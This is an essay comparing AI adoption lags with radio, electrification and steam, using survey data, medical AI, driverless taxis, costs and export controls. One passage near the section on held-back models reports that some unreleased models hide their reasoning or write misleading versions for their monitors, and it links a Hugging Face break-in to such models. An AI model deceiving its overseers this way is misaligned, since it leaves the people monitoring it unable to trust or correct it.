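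Brin's prediction was off by about three years for a few suburbs of Phoenix, and by much more for most other places. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. It gave about 15 million in 2025. Uber's drivers made about 11 billion trips worldwide in 2024, more than 700 times as many.

Driverless taxis are common in a few neighborhoods. Willison arrived at a San Francisco conference in October 2025 and saw more Waymos than ordinary cars on the road outside. That is one person's impression of one street, but it suggests that a national average can be misleading when a service opens city by city. Eleven years after Mahan's ride, most Americans still live where they can't order a driverless taxi.

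### Software that reads medical images

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto audience in November 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

He had good reason to expect progress. That same month, Google researchers reported a program that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as accurately as eye specialists. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, another company's product for the same task. It was the first such system able to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the picture. By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 950 AI devices for radiology.

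But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and American training programs offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. That year Hinton, whose ten-year prediction ran until November 2026, told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

His forecast about software's performance was fairly accurate, since software did match or beat specialists at some narrow tasks within his ten years. But his career advice assumed that a radiologist's work consists of those tasks. A medical student who followed it would have stayed out of a profession that was short of people for the whole decade.

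Surveys suggest that around half of radiologists use AI. In an American survey in 2020, about 30% said they used it. In a European survey in 2024, 48% did, up from 20% in 2018. However, the European survey had only 572 respondents, and a radiologist who used one program for one kind of scan counted the same as one who used AI all day.

A technology can be widely used without doing what people bought it for, as happened with mammography software. The FDA approved the first computer program for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998. By 2008 radiologists used such programs on about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, covered. But a 2015 study of more than 600,000 mammograms found that radiologists were no more accurate with the programs than without them.

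Newer software has done better. A Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women used AI to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram, and to mark suspicious areas. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, though a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the final results, from January 2026, women in the AI group had no more cancers diagnosed between screenings than the other women, and probably slightly fewer.

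### How many people and firms use AI

The best American series on AI use comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They survey several thousand people aged 18 to 64 online and weight the answers to match the population. They explain what generative AI is, give ChatGPT and other products as examples, and ask separately whether people use it for their job and outside work. About 45% used generative AI in the second half of 2024, and 55% in August 2025.

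By this measure, generative AI reached mass adoption in the first half of 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT. Radio was slower, taking ten and a half years after KDKA's election broadcast, though the figure of 38 years is mistaken. Bick, Blandin and Deming compared AI with technologies more recent than radio. About 20% of people used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market model, and about 30% used the internet after the same length of time.

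Other surveys give very different numbers because they ask different people different questions. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) collects several of them. The Pew Research Center asks adults of all ages whether they have ever used ChatGPT, and 18% said yes in July 2023, 23% in February 2024 and 44% in a 2026 publication. Pew includes people over 64, who use AI less, and doesn't count people who use only a competing product.

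Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont, and 82.7% said they were using generative AI in the autumn semester of 2024. They invited all 2,760 students and analyzed 634 responses, which may overrepresent students interested in AI. But the student newspaper's survey a few months later, which asked a different question and had a larger sample, found a similar 85.2%. Based on when current users said they started, 37% of all students were using AI by the end of 2023 and 57% by the summer of 2024. So half of the students had adopted it about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, perhaps a year before half the country had.

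In 2025, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 in the European Union had used generative AI tools in the previous three months, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, used these data to look for a year when each country's internet use was within five percentage points of its 2025 AI use, and found one for sixteen countries. Austria's 39% for AI corresponds to its internet use in 2003, Portugal's 39% to 2007, and Greece's 44% to 2010.

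The matched years give a rough idea of speed, although Watanabe did not set out to measure it. They run from 2003 to 2010, 10 to 17 years after the Mosaic browser appeared, while generative AI reached the same level about three years after ChatGPT's release. But most of these countries took up the internet late. In Germany, France, Sweden and nine other EU members, internet use was already well above today's AI use when the records begin, so the comparison exaggerates how much faster AI has spread in Europe as a whole.

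Watanabe did measure inequality by education. In the typical matched country, the share of AI users was 29 percentage points higher among people with a university-level education than among those with the least schooling. For the internet, at a similar level of overall use, the gap was 56 points. The size of the difference between the two gaps is uncertain, because Europeans have become better educated since the 2000s. When Watanabe tried to allow for that, using fewer countries, the AI gap was only 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet gap. Eurostat also counts teenagers who are still at school as having little education, which complicates the figures. In Czechia, 47% of the least educated group used AI, compared with 35% of the whole population.

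AI use is harder to measure among businesses than among individuals. Until late 2025, a US Census Bureau survey with a rotating sample of about 1.2 million firms asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from under 4% in the autumn of 2023 to about 10% two years later. A bakery that used ChatGPT to write advertisements might reasonably have said no. The Bureau then changed the question to ask about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording.

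| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI at work or elsewhere | 55% in August 2025 |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for their job | 37% in August 2025 |
| Pew | All American adults | Ever having used ChatGPT | 44%, published in 2026 |
| Eurostat | EU residents aged 16 to 74 | Using generative AI in the last three months | 32.7% in 2025 |
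| Contractor and Reyes | Students at one US college | Using generative AI during the semester | 82.7% in late 2024 |
| Census Bureau, old question | US businesses | Using AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | About 10% in autumn 2025 |
| Census Bureau, new question | US businesses | Using AI in any business function in the last two weeks | About 17% at the end of 2025 |

The survey of businesses counts a firm with five employees the same as one with 50,000. Large firms use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than 17%. Workers can also use AI without their employer's knowledge. Both facts help explain how 37% of workers could be using AI for their jobs when far fewer businesses said they did.

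### How much of the work AI does

Reach is the number of people who use a technology, and depth is how much they use it for. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a month counts the same toward reach as a programmer who gives it most of her work.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice as many as two years earlier. That figure includes people who used it just a few times a year. Only 19% used it several times a week, and 8% used it daily. At Middlebury, where nearly all students used AI, 37% used it at least a few times a week and 11% used it every day or almost every day.

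Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask people how long they spend using AI. They estimated that 5.7% of all American working hours involved generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. If users work ordinary hours, that comes to about 15% of the average user's working time, or six hours of a 40-hour week. Such estimates depend on memory, and time spent "using" a program that runs in the background is hard to judge.

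People use AI for only 5.7% of working hours, which helps to explain why it has had such a small effect on the economy so far. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments in real workplaces and found that AI typically made people 15 to 30% more productive at the tasks they used it for. If that gain applies to 5.7% of working hours, total output rises by only 1 or 2%. Workers in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey reported saving 1.6% of all working hours, which is in the same range. In Denmark, *AI and jobs* found effects on jobs and pay of less than 1%. The average can hide larger changes for some people. For example, American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%.

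Another measure of depth is how much work people hand over to AI. Appel and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used an AI model to sort a million conversations with Claude, the company's chat assistant. In the winter of 2024 to 2025, users gave Claude a complete task and left it to do the work in 27% of conversations. By August 2025 the share was 39%. Appel and colleagues also count conversations in which users mainly reported back on errors as automation, which brings the August total to 49%. Over the same period, the share of tasks that created new code doubled from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share that corrected errors in code fell from 16.1% to 13.3%.

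The trend was less steady than it looked, because Anthropic's next edition found that automation had fallen back to 45% by November 2025. The figures also depend on which model classifies the conversations. An older version of Claude put the August figure at 45% instead of 49%. Claude's users are also an unusual group, and more than a third of their conversations concern computing and mathematics. Israel uses Claude seven times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria a fifth as much.

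Businesses that connect their own software directly to Claude delegate much more to it, and automation made up 77% of their use. This is partly a matter of definition, since companies usually write such software to complete tasks without a person in the conversation. All of these percentages are shares of Claude use, not of all the work that people do.

### A diagnosis system still waiting for a hospital

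Medicine has a newer gap between what AI can do in tests and what people use it for. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

Most medical AI receives a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once, but MAI-DxO has to request them. It simulates a panel of clinical experts working on the case together, and a coordinating program decides what to do next, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). It begins with the patient's history and physical examination, orders tests based on what it learns, and revises its working diagnosis as the results arrive. The simulation reveals findings only on request and adds up what the tests would have cost, so ordering every test is a poor strategy.

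The main test used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. MAI-DxO gave the expected diagnosis in 83% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians with textbooks and online references did so in 36%, and physicians without them in 22%. The system was a little over twice as accurate as the first group and almost four times as accurate as the second. The first comparison is fairer because doctors can look things up at work.

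On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The gap was narrower because the physicians did better. A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money still solved 81% of the complex cases.

These large differences would matter a great deal in a hospital, but they may not hold there. The doctors worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally send a baffling case to a team of specialists. They were also generalists, and a journal had chosen the cases because they were unusual. The simulation ended with a diagnosis, so it could not show whether patients would have received better treatment or lived longer. The text also left out information doctors ordinarily rely on, such as how ill a patient looks.

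Earlier studies had raised similar doubts. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses, Mass General Brigham study* describes a test of 21 general language models on 29 standard cases. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms before the answer is clear. Doctors have to do this at the start, when a wrong guess can send a patient home. MAI-DxO's step-by-step method addresses this weakness more directly than a test that supplies all the evidence.

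When a study in Science reported that a language model had outperformed emergency doctors, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called the press release too optimistic. The model had given second opinions on written records but had not made decisions in real time or managed patients, he pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model on*.

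Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. Microsoft first published results for MAI-DxO in June 2025, and at least 17 months have passed without a commercial product.

Doctors do use other kinds of AI. In a late 2024 survey of nearly 1,200 American physicians by their professional association, two-thirds said they used some form of it. Only about one in eight used it to help with a diagnosis, while more used it for paperwork.

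### Lags by case

The table applies radio's milestones to all of these cases, counting unfinished ones up to December 2026.

| Case | Demonstration | First commercial use | Mass adoption | Demonstration to first commercial use | Demonstration to mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Half of Americans aged 18 to 64, first half of 2025 | 2½ years | About 5 years |
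| Coding agents | Devin, March 2024 | Devin, December 2024 | About 31% of surveyed programmers in mid-2025, no later figure | 9 months | More than 16 months |
| Driverless taxis | Ride in Austin, October 2015 | Phoenix, October 2020 | Not reached | 5 years | More than 11 years |
| Medical images, with deep learning | Google's eye-disease program, November 2016 | IDx-DR, April 2018 | About half of surveyed European radiologists, 2024 | 17 months | About 7½ years |
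| Step-by-step diagnosis | MAI-DxO, June 2025 | None announced | Not reached | More than 17 months | More than 17 months |

The four capabilities that have reached first commercial use took about two and a half years on average. Chat assistants took about that long, but coding agents took less than a third of that time and taxis took twice as long. The average excludes MAI-DxO, which has not yet reached commercial use. Including it would raise the average only if it takes longer than two and a half years, which is not yet known.

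These dates are as debatable as radio's. Someone who thinks GPT-3 was too clumsy to count as a chat assistant could start with ChatGPT, which cuts the time to mass adoption from five years to a little over two. Starting driverless taxis with the 2005 desert race adds a decade. The row for medical images starts with a program for eye specialists and ends with a survey of radiologists, because nobody has tracked one product from its first test to use by half of a profession.

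A stricter standard for mass adoption would reorder the table. If a technology had to be involved in half of the relevant work, chat assistants would fall far short, since they are used in under 6% of American working hours. Coding agents might come first, since some companies already say that AI writes most of their code. The mammography programs of 2008, which had no measurable benefit, would easily meet the standard.

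The lag can also differ greatly between uses of similar language models. The first version of MAI-DxO coordinated models that companies already sold to the public, including one of OpenAI's. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could describe their symptoms to that model in 2025, and many people surely did, but the hospital study still has no starting date.

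## Which causes of radio's delay apply to AI

Missing components, the need to buy a receiver, patents, war and the lack of a paying use all delayed radio. Some of these hardly affect AI, but companies have to change how they work to get much out of AI, an obstacle that radio mostly escaped. Microsoft's diagnosis system, for example, runs on ordinary computers and solved most of its test cases, so it doesn't need a new component, as radio needed the triode. It still needs a trial with real patients, and after that hospitals will have to decide who acts on its advice.

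### Missing components

A single part, the triode, solved several of radio's problems. AI's remaining gaps are less closely related, and the main ones are probably reliability, learning on the job and robotics.

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A research group may set a higher standard than most employers, but the six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

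Small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it catches none of them. It will complete a 100-step job correctly in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of attempts. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right. Agents do better than this because they catch many of their own mistakes, but employers worry about the mistakes that nobody catches.

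An AI program can also be accurate in tests but not in use. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on how fast AI will spread, describes a program that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Language models learn mostly during training. An agent can keep notes from one job to the next, but a new employee also picks up things that nobody writes down, such as which customers need a phone call and whose approval really counts. Companies keep other useful knowledge secret, so developers can't train on it. A model that learned from its own work as well as a person does would remove much of this problem. Such a model is probably the closest AI equivalent to the triode, the part that early radio lacked.

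Robots are the most obvious missing technology, since a chat assistant can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. Investors are putting a lot of money into robots, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that by the end of the decade, the physical parts of scientific research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts.

People use AI despite these gaps, whereas nobody could have run a transcontinental radiotelephone service without an amplifier. AI today is more like radio just after 1915, when tubes could do every job but lasted about 50 hours on average. Engineers knew what to improve, and people could already use the tubes for anything that didn't require them to be dependable.

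### What falling costs can fix

The cost of running AI has fallen very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) worked out the cheapest way at different dates to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On a test of PhD-level science, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

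Across all five tests, the cost of a given score fell by about 47% every three months, or about 13-fold a year. The decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), has detailed data starting in 2023.

Other estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from a 3-fold to a 1,000-fold fall in price a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the lowest is far faster than the fall in the average price of a radio tube, which was about 16% a year between 1922 and 1932.

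But a lower price speeds adoption only if price was the obstacle, and radio spread quickly in the 1920s even as the average set got more expensive. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, using the name Mira, made a similar point about AI. A company that wants finished work also pays for failed attempts, software to check the results, and the person who approves them.

If an agent does a job for $5 and an employee spends $20 worth of time checking it, the total cost is $25. A 13-fold drop in the agent's cost would reduce the total to $20.38, a saving of only 18%, and even a free agent would leave the $20 cost of checking. The company would save much more if it could check the work faster or stop checking it, and for that it needs a more reliable agent.

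Cheaper AI can sometimes be made more reliable, though. After a 13-fold fall in cost, a company can make 13 attempts for the price of one and keep the best. This works well for code that has to pass tests or a proof that a program can check, but badly for a legal strategy or a medical treatment, where it may take months to learn which attempt was right.

### Phones, chips and electricity

Radio listeners had to get a receiver first, but most people could use ChatGPT on an internet-connected phone or computer they already had. This difference probably did more than anything about AI itself to make ChatGPT spread faster than radio. If every home had already had a receiver, stations could have had a national audience in 1922.

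AI users also get improvements without buying anything. A crystal set bought in 1922 was no better in 1929, and its owner had to replace it to get a loudspeaker. When OpenAI puts a better model into ChatGPT, people can use it the same day. They don't depend entirely on the large companies either. According to a 2025 review by Epoch AI, the best free models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models.

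The equipment AI does need is in data centers. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Limits on chips, construction and power can all slow the building of AI data centers. Sequoia Capital, an investor in AI companies, expected limited capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most advanced chips, to become a serious problem in 2026. It also pointed to generators, cooling units and skilled construction workers, since a delay in any of them can hold up a whole building. The largest data centers draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces, and connecting to the grid can take years. The builders of the Colossus data center in Memphis brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection.

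These shortages limit how much work AI does more than how many people use it. An agent that works on a software project for hours needs far more computing than a short answer to a question. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running agents is growing 4.6-fold in a year, accounting for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, writes that there could soon be enough capacity for nearly 2 billion agents, but that is an upper bound and assumes they all run on cheap models.

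AI has mostly avoided radio's slowest stage. Its shortages resemble the shortage of good tubes during and after the war, which a few large manufacturers could fix by building factories.

### Patents, export rules and models held back

AI companies have had little trouble with patents. Google patented the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, but it also published the idea in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Copyright has caused more disputes. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but Claude stayed on sale throughout the lawsuit.

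American export rules on chips are closer to RCA's refusal to sell tubes to rival suppliers of ship radio. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. Some chips still reach China despite the rules, and trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia, according to Stewart. The rules restrict who can build AI much more than who can use it, since Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download.

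Until June 2026 the US government had never forced a leading American model off the market. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary program to give the government access to the most advanced models, and expressly did not authorize a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. By 1 July people around the world could use Fable 5 again (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

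On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could treat such a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The center often criticizes the administration, but the order of events supports its argument.

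| Restriction | What it stopped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime closure, April 1917 | All private radio stations in the US | 2½ years for amateur transmitters |
| Export controls, 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user | About 19 days |
| Government request, 26 June 2026 | General release of GPT-5.6 | 12 days until the government cleared it |

The 1917 closure lasted about fifty times as long as the controls on Anthropic. The closure also covered every private station, while Anthropic's customers could switch to another company's model. The government's framework doesn't cover models that anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

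The delays may get longer. The government had still not published its framework in October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers. A company that can't find out the rules has to plan for a delay of unknown length. Radio manufacturers in 1920 faced similar uncertainty about who owned the feedback circuit.

AI companies also hold back their own models, and nothing similar happened to radio. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer think the most powerful internal models can be released safely. These models have been hard to control in tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Staff are discussing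 whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

The sources are anonymous, and neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but it also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

If the companies do hold models back, the lag between demonstration and first commercial use will grow for the most advanced capabilities. This has already started in mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But it might be several years before holding back new models slows the spread of AI through the economy, because most companies have barely begun to use the models already available.

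### Who pays for AI

Early broadcasters couldn't charge listeners because anyone with a receiver could tune in. AI companies don't have this problem because they run their models on their own computers and can require users to log in and pay.

Businesses pay according to how much text a model processes and generates. Some individuals pay for monthly subscriptions, but most use the free versions. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans, as American radio stations had turned to advertising about a century earlier.

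Free users are a bigger problem for OpenAI than they were for a radio station. A station's costs were the same whether it had a thousand listeners or a million, and each new listener made its advertising more valuable. OpenAI has to pay for the computing used to answer every question. The cost of answering a given question is falling, but people keep asking harder questions, which take more computing.

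Investors cover much of the gap. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that some of the fall in prices was a subsidy from investors who accept losses while the companies grow. If so, prices could stop falling, or even rise, when the investors want profits, though competition from free Chinese models would limit any increase.

Westinghouse faced a comparable risk when it relied on receiver sales to pay for KDKA, but it did not yet know whether broadcasting could make money at all. AI companies already have customers who pay for the service, so AI has not been delayed by the lack of a paying use. Lack of revenue could still limit how much free AI people get.

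### Why factories took forty years to electrify

A family could listen to a radio without changing anything else in its life, but many companies have found AI harder to fit in. The best-known account of why adopting a new technology takes so long is a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He used the history of electric motors to try to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

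Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and if a belt or the engine broke, work stopped in much of the building. Machines that needed the most power had to be near the engine, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short.

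At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the factory worked much as before. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Workers could then switch machines on and off separately, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a lighter, single-story building with room for cranes and better lighting.

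A company usually needed a new building to get these gains, and a steam-powered factory in good condition was too valuable to abandon. David found that the change came first in industries that were expanding and had to build anyway, such as tobacco, vehicles and electrical machinery. Architects and engineers also had to learn to design the new factories, and electricity had to become cheaper, which happened when large power companies replaced small local generators.

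Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David estimates that growth in electric motors could statistically account for about half of that increase. Industries that bought more motors may also have improved for other reasons, such as better management, so the true share could be lower.

New technologies didn't always spread quickly in homes. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899, because a house needed wiring and a power station nearby. Radio spread faster partly because it needed little from the house, and a battery set didn't need a socket. The need to reorganize was only one of the reasons factories were slow to adopt electricity.

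AI raises similar questions at work. If an agent writes a contract, someone has to decide how carefully to check it, who does the checking, and who is responsible for mistakes. If an agent writes ten times as much code as before, the people who review code become the bottleneck. A company can give its staff a chat assistant in an afternoon, much as a factory owner could swap a steam engine for an electric motor, but most of the gain may come from redesigning the work around the new technology.

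Microsoft makes this argument to businesses, citing the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's J-curve, in which productivity dips when companies adopt a technology because they spend time and money on training and new methods before seeing the benefits. Microsoft sells AI to these companies, so it has an interest in their blaming disappointing results on their own organization rather than its product. But the J-curve fairly describes what happened with electric motors.

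### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, but they expect this to take decades. They argue that better models alone won't speed this up much, because most of the delay comes after a model is built.

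*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. In slides with the same title, Narayanan lists the gap between capability and reliability as a limit on products, and learning and safety as limits on early use. He puts changes to organizations, laws and norms last, with factory electrification as his example.

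The stages also feed back into each other. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's cars, which go back about twenty years, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Chess can be simulated perfectly, while a car has to drive in real traffic before its makers learn what goes wrong. Waymo's parked cars once kept neighbors awake by honking at each other at night, which no simulation had predicted.

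Older technologies support this view. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but factories didn't use steam widely for more than fifty years, and steamships and locomotives took about a century. Early engines were too heavy and burned too much coal to be useful away from mines. Railroads increased the demand for horses at first, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station.

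Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence about AI itself is the difference between how many people use it and how much they use it. Narayanan pointed out that when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. That share had risen by August 2025 but was still under 6%. Some institutions also don't modernize even when they have good reason to. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that air traffic control still relies on equipment from the mid-twentieth century.

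The record of AI predictions fits too. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but says his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, as he has conceded.

A survey of AI researchers doesn't show that AI will spread slowly, though some people have used it as evidence for this. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the typical respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labor only by 2116. They explain that full automation also requires economic deployment. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A job is made up of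 tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile, and the 69-year gap reflects how people answer surveys more than how fast AI will spread.

### The case for fast diffusion

The main reply is that AI can do some of the adapting itself. With steam engines and electric motors, people had to design the locomotives, lay the track and plan the new factories, and there were only so many engineers. An AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's records. If it could also work out how the company operates and train the staff, the slowest part of the process would speed up as the models improved.

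Someone who gets an illustration from an image generator instead of an artist doesn't have to reorganize anything, because the picture arrives as a file either way. Companies regularly hire people without redesigning themselves, since a person can learn the existing job. AI that could do the same would spread with less reorganization than a new kind of motor requires.

The first companies to adopt AI may also be new ones. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, or countries with few regulations, could use AI heavily and take customers from more cautious rivals. Electrification gives this some support, because the expanding industries David describes changed first, but for decades they didn't push the rest of manufacturing to change.

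Finally, AI improves while it spreads. A company that decided in 2024 that agents were too unreliable may find them good enough two years later, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled, according to Stewart.

The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can. If so, no jobs will be left to reorganize. He thinks no task is out of reach, because a developer can pay enough people to record themselves doing it and add the recordings to the next model's training data.

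Recording people at work would capture some of the unwritten knowledge that companies rely on. But recordings are least helpful for rare events, since a thousand hours of ordinary work may not include one serious emergency. Waymo has recorded a huge amount of driving and still opens its service city by city.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that even AI that improves itself would face many limits from outside the system, which a better design can't remove. A new drug needs trials in people, for example, and a society won't let an AI run large experiments on its economy. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect liability and public anger to restrain companies that give AI too much freedom. The break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, shows why customers might be cautious. Mills attributes it to unreleased models.

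But many of these limits apply much more strongly in medicine, transport and other fields where a mistake can kill someone. Nobody has to run a clinical trial to use AI for bookkeeping, translation or most programming.

How far very capable AI could speed up physical work is still mostly guesswork. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks a large population of superhuman agents could develop spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but says hardly anyone has worked out how long specific inventions would then take. One exception is Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and found that it could double in size within weeks. His estimate assumes plenty of robot labor, which doesn't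 exist yet.

Both sides have changed their emphasis since 2025. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organization to study self-improvement and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace.

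### What each side expects by 2030

The most detailed fast scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. In November 2025, three of them and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything people can do, but faster and cheaper.

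Both groups agree that AI will spread gradually until strong AGI exists, and that the comparison with earlier technologies will fail if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years. They disagree less about how companies adopt today's AI than about what kind of AI will come next and whether developers can build it without years of real-world feedback.

| By 2030 | Narayanan and Kapoor | The three *AI 2027* authors |
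|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Not soon, and scaling up models in a laboratory won't produce it | Even odds by 2030, 2033 or 2035, depending on the author |
| Test scores | AI may match experts on most current tests, but this says little about jobs | The same scores, with some tests giving important evidence about automating AI research |
| Simple errands, such as booking a flight online | May still fail at the end of 2029, and a full fix will take much longer than ten years | May still fail at the end of 2029, with a fix plausible by 2030 and likely by 2035 |
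| Jobs | People will still be better at many jobs in 50 years | People will still do most work in early 2029, but not for long after strong AGI |

The table shows why 2030 may not settle the argument. Two of the three *AI 2027* authors put their even-odds date after 2030, so an ordinary 2030 wouldn't refute them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept very high test scores without giving up their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says they don't offer detailed scenarios of later years because so much depends on what people and governments choose to do.

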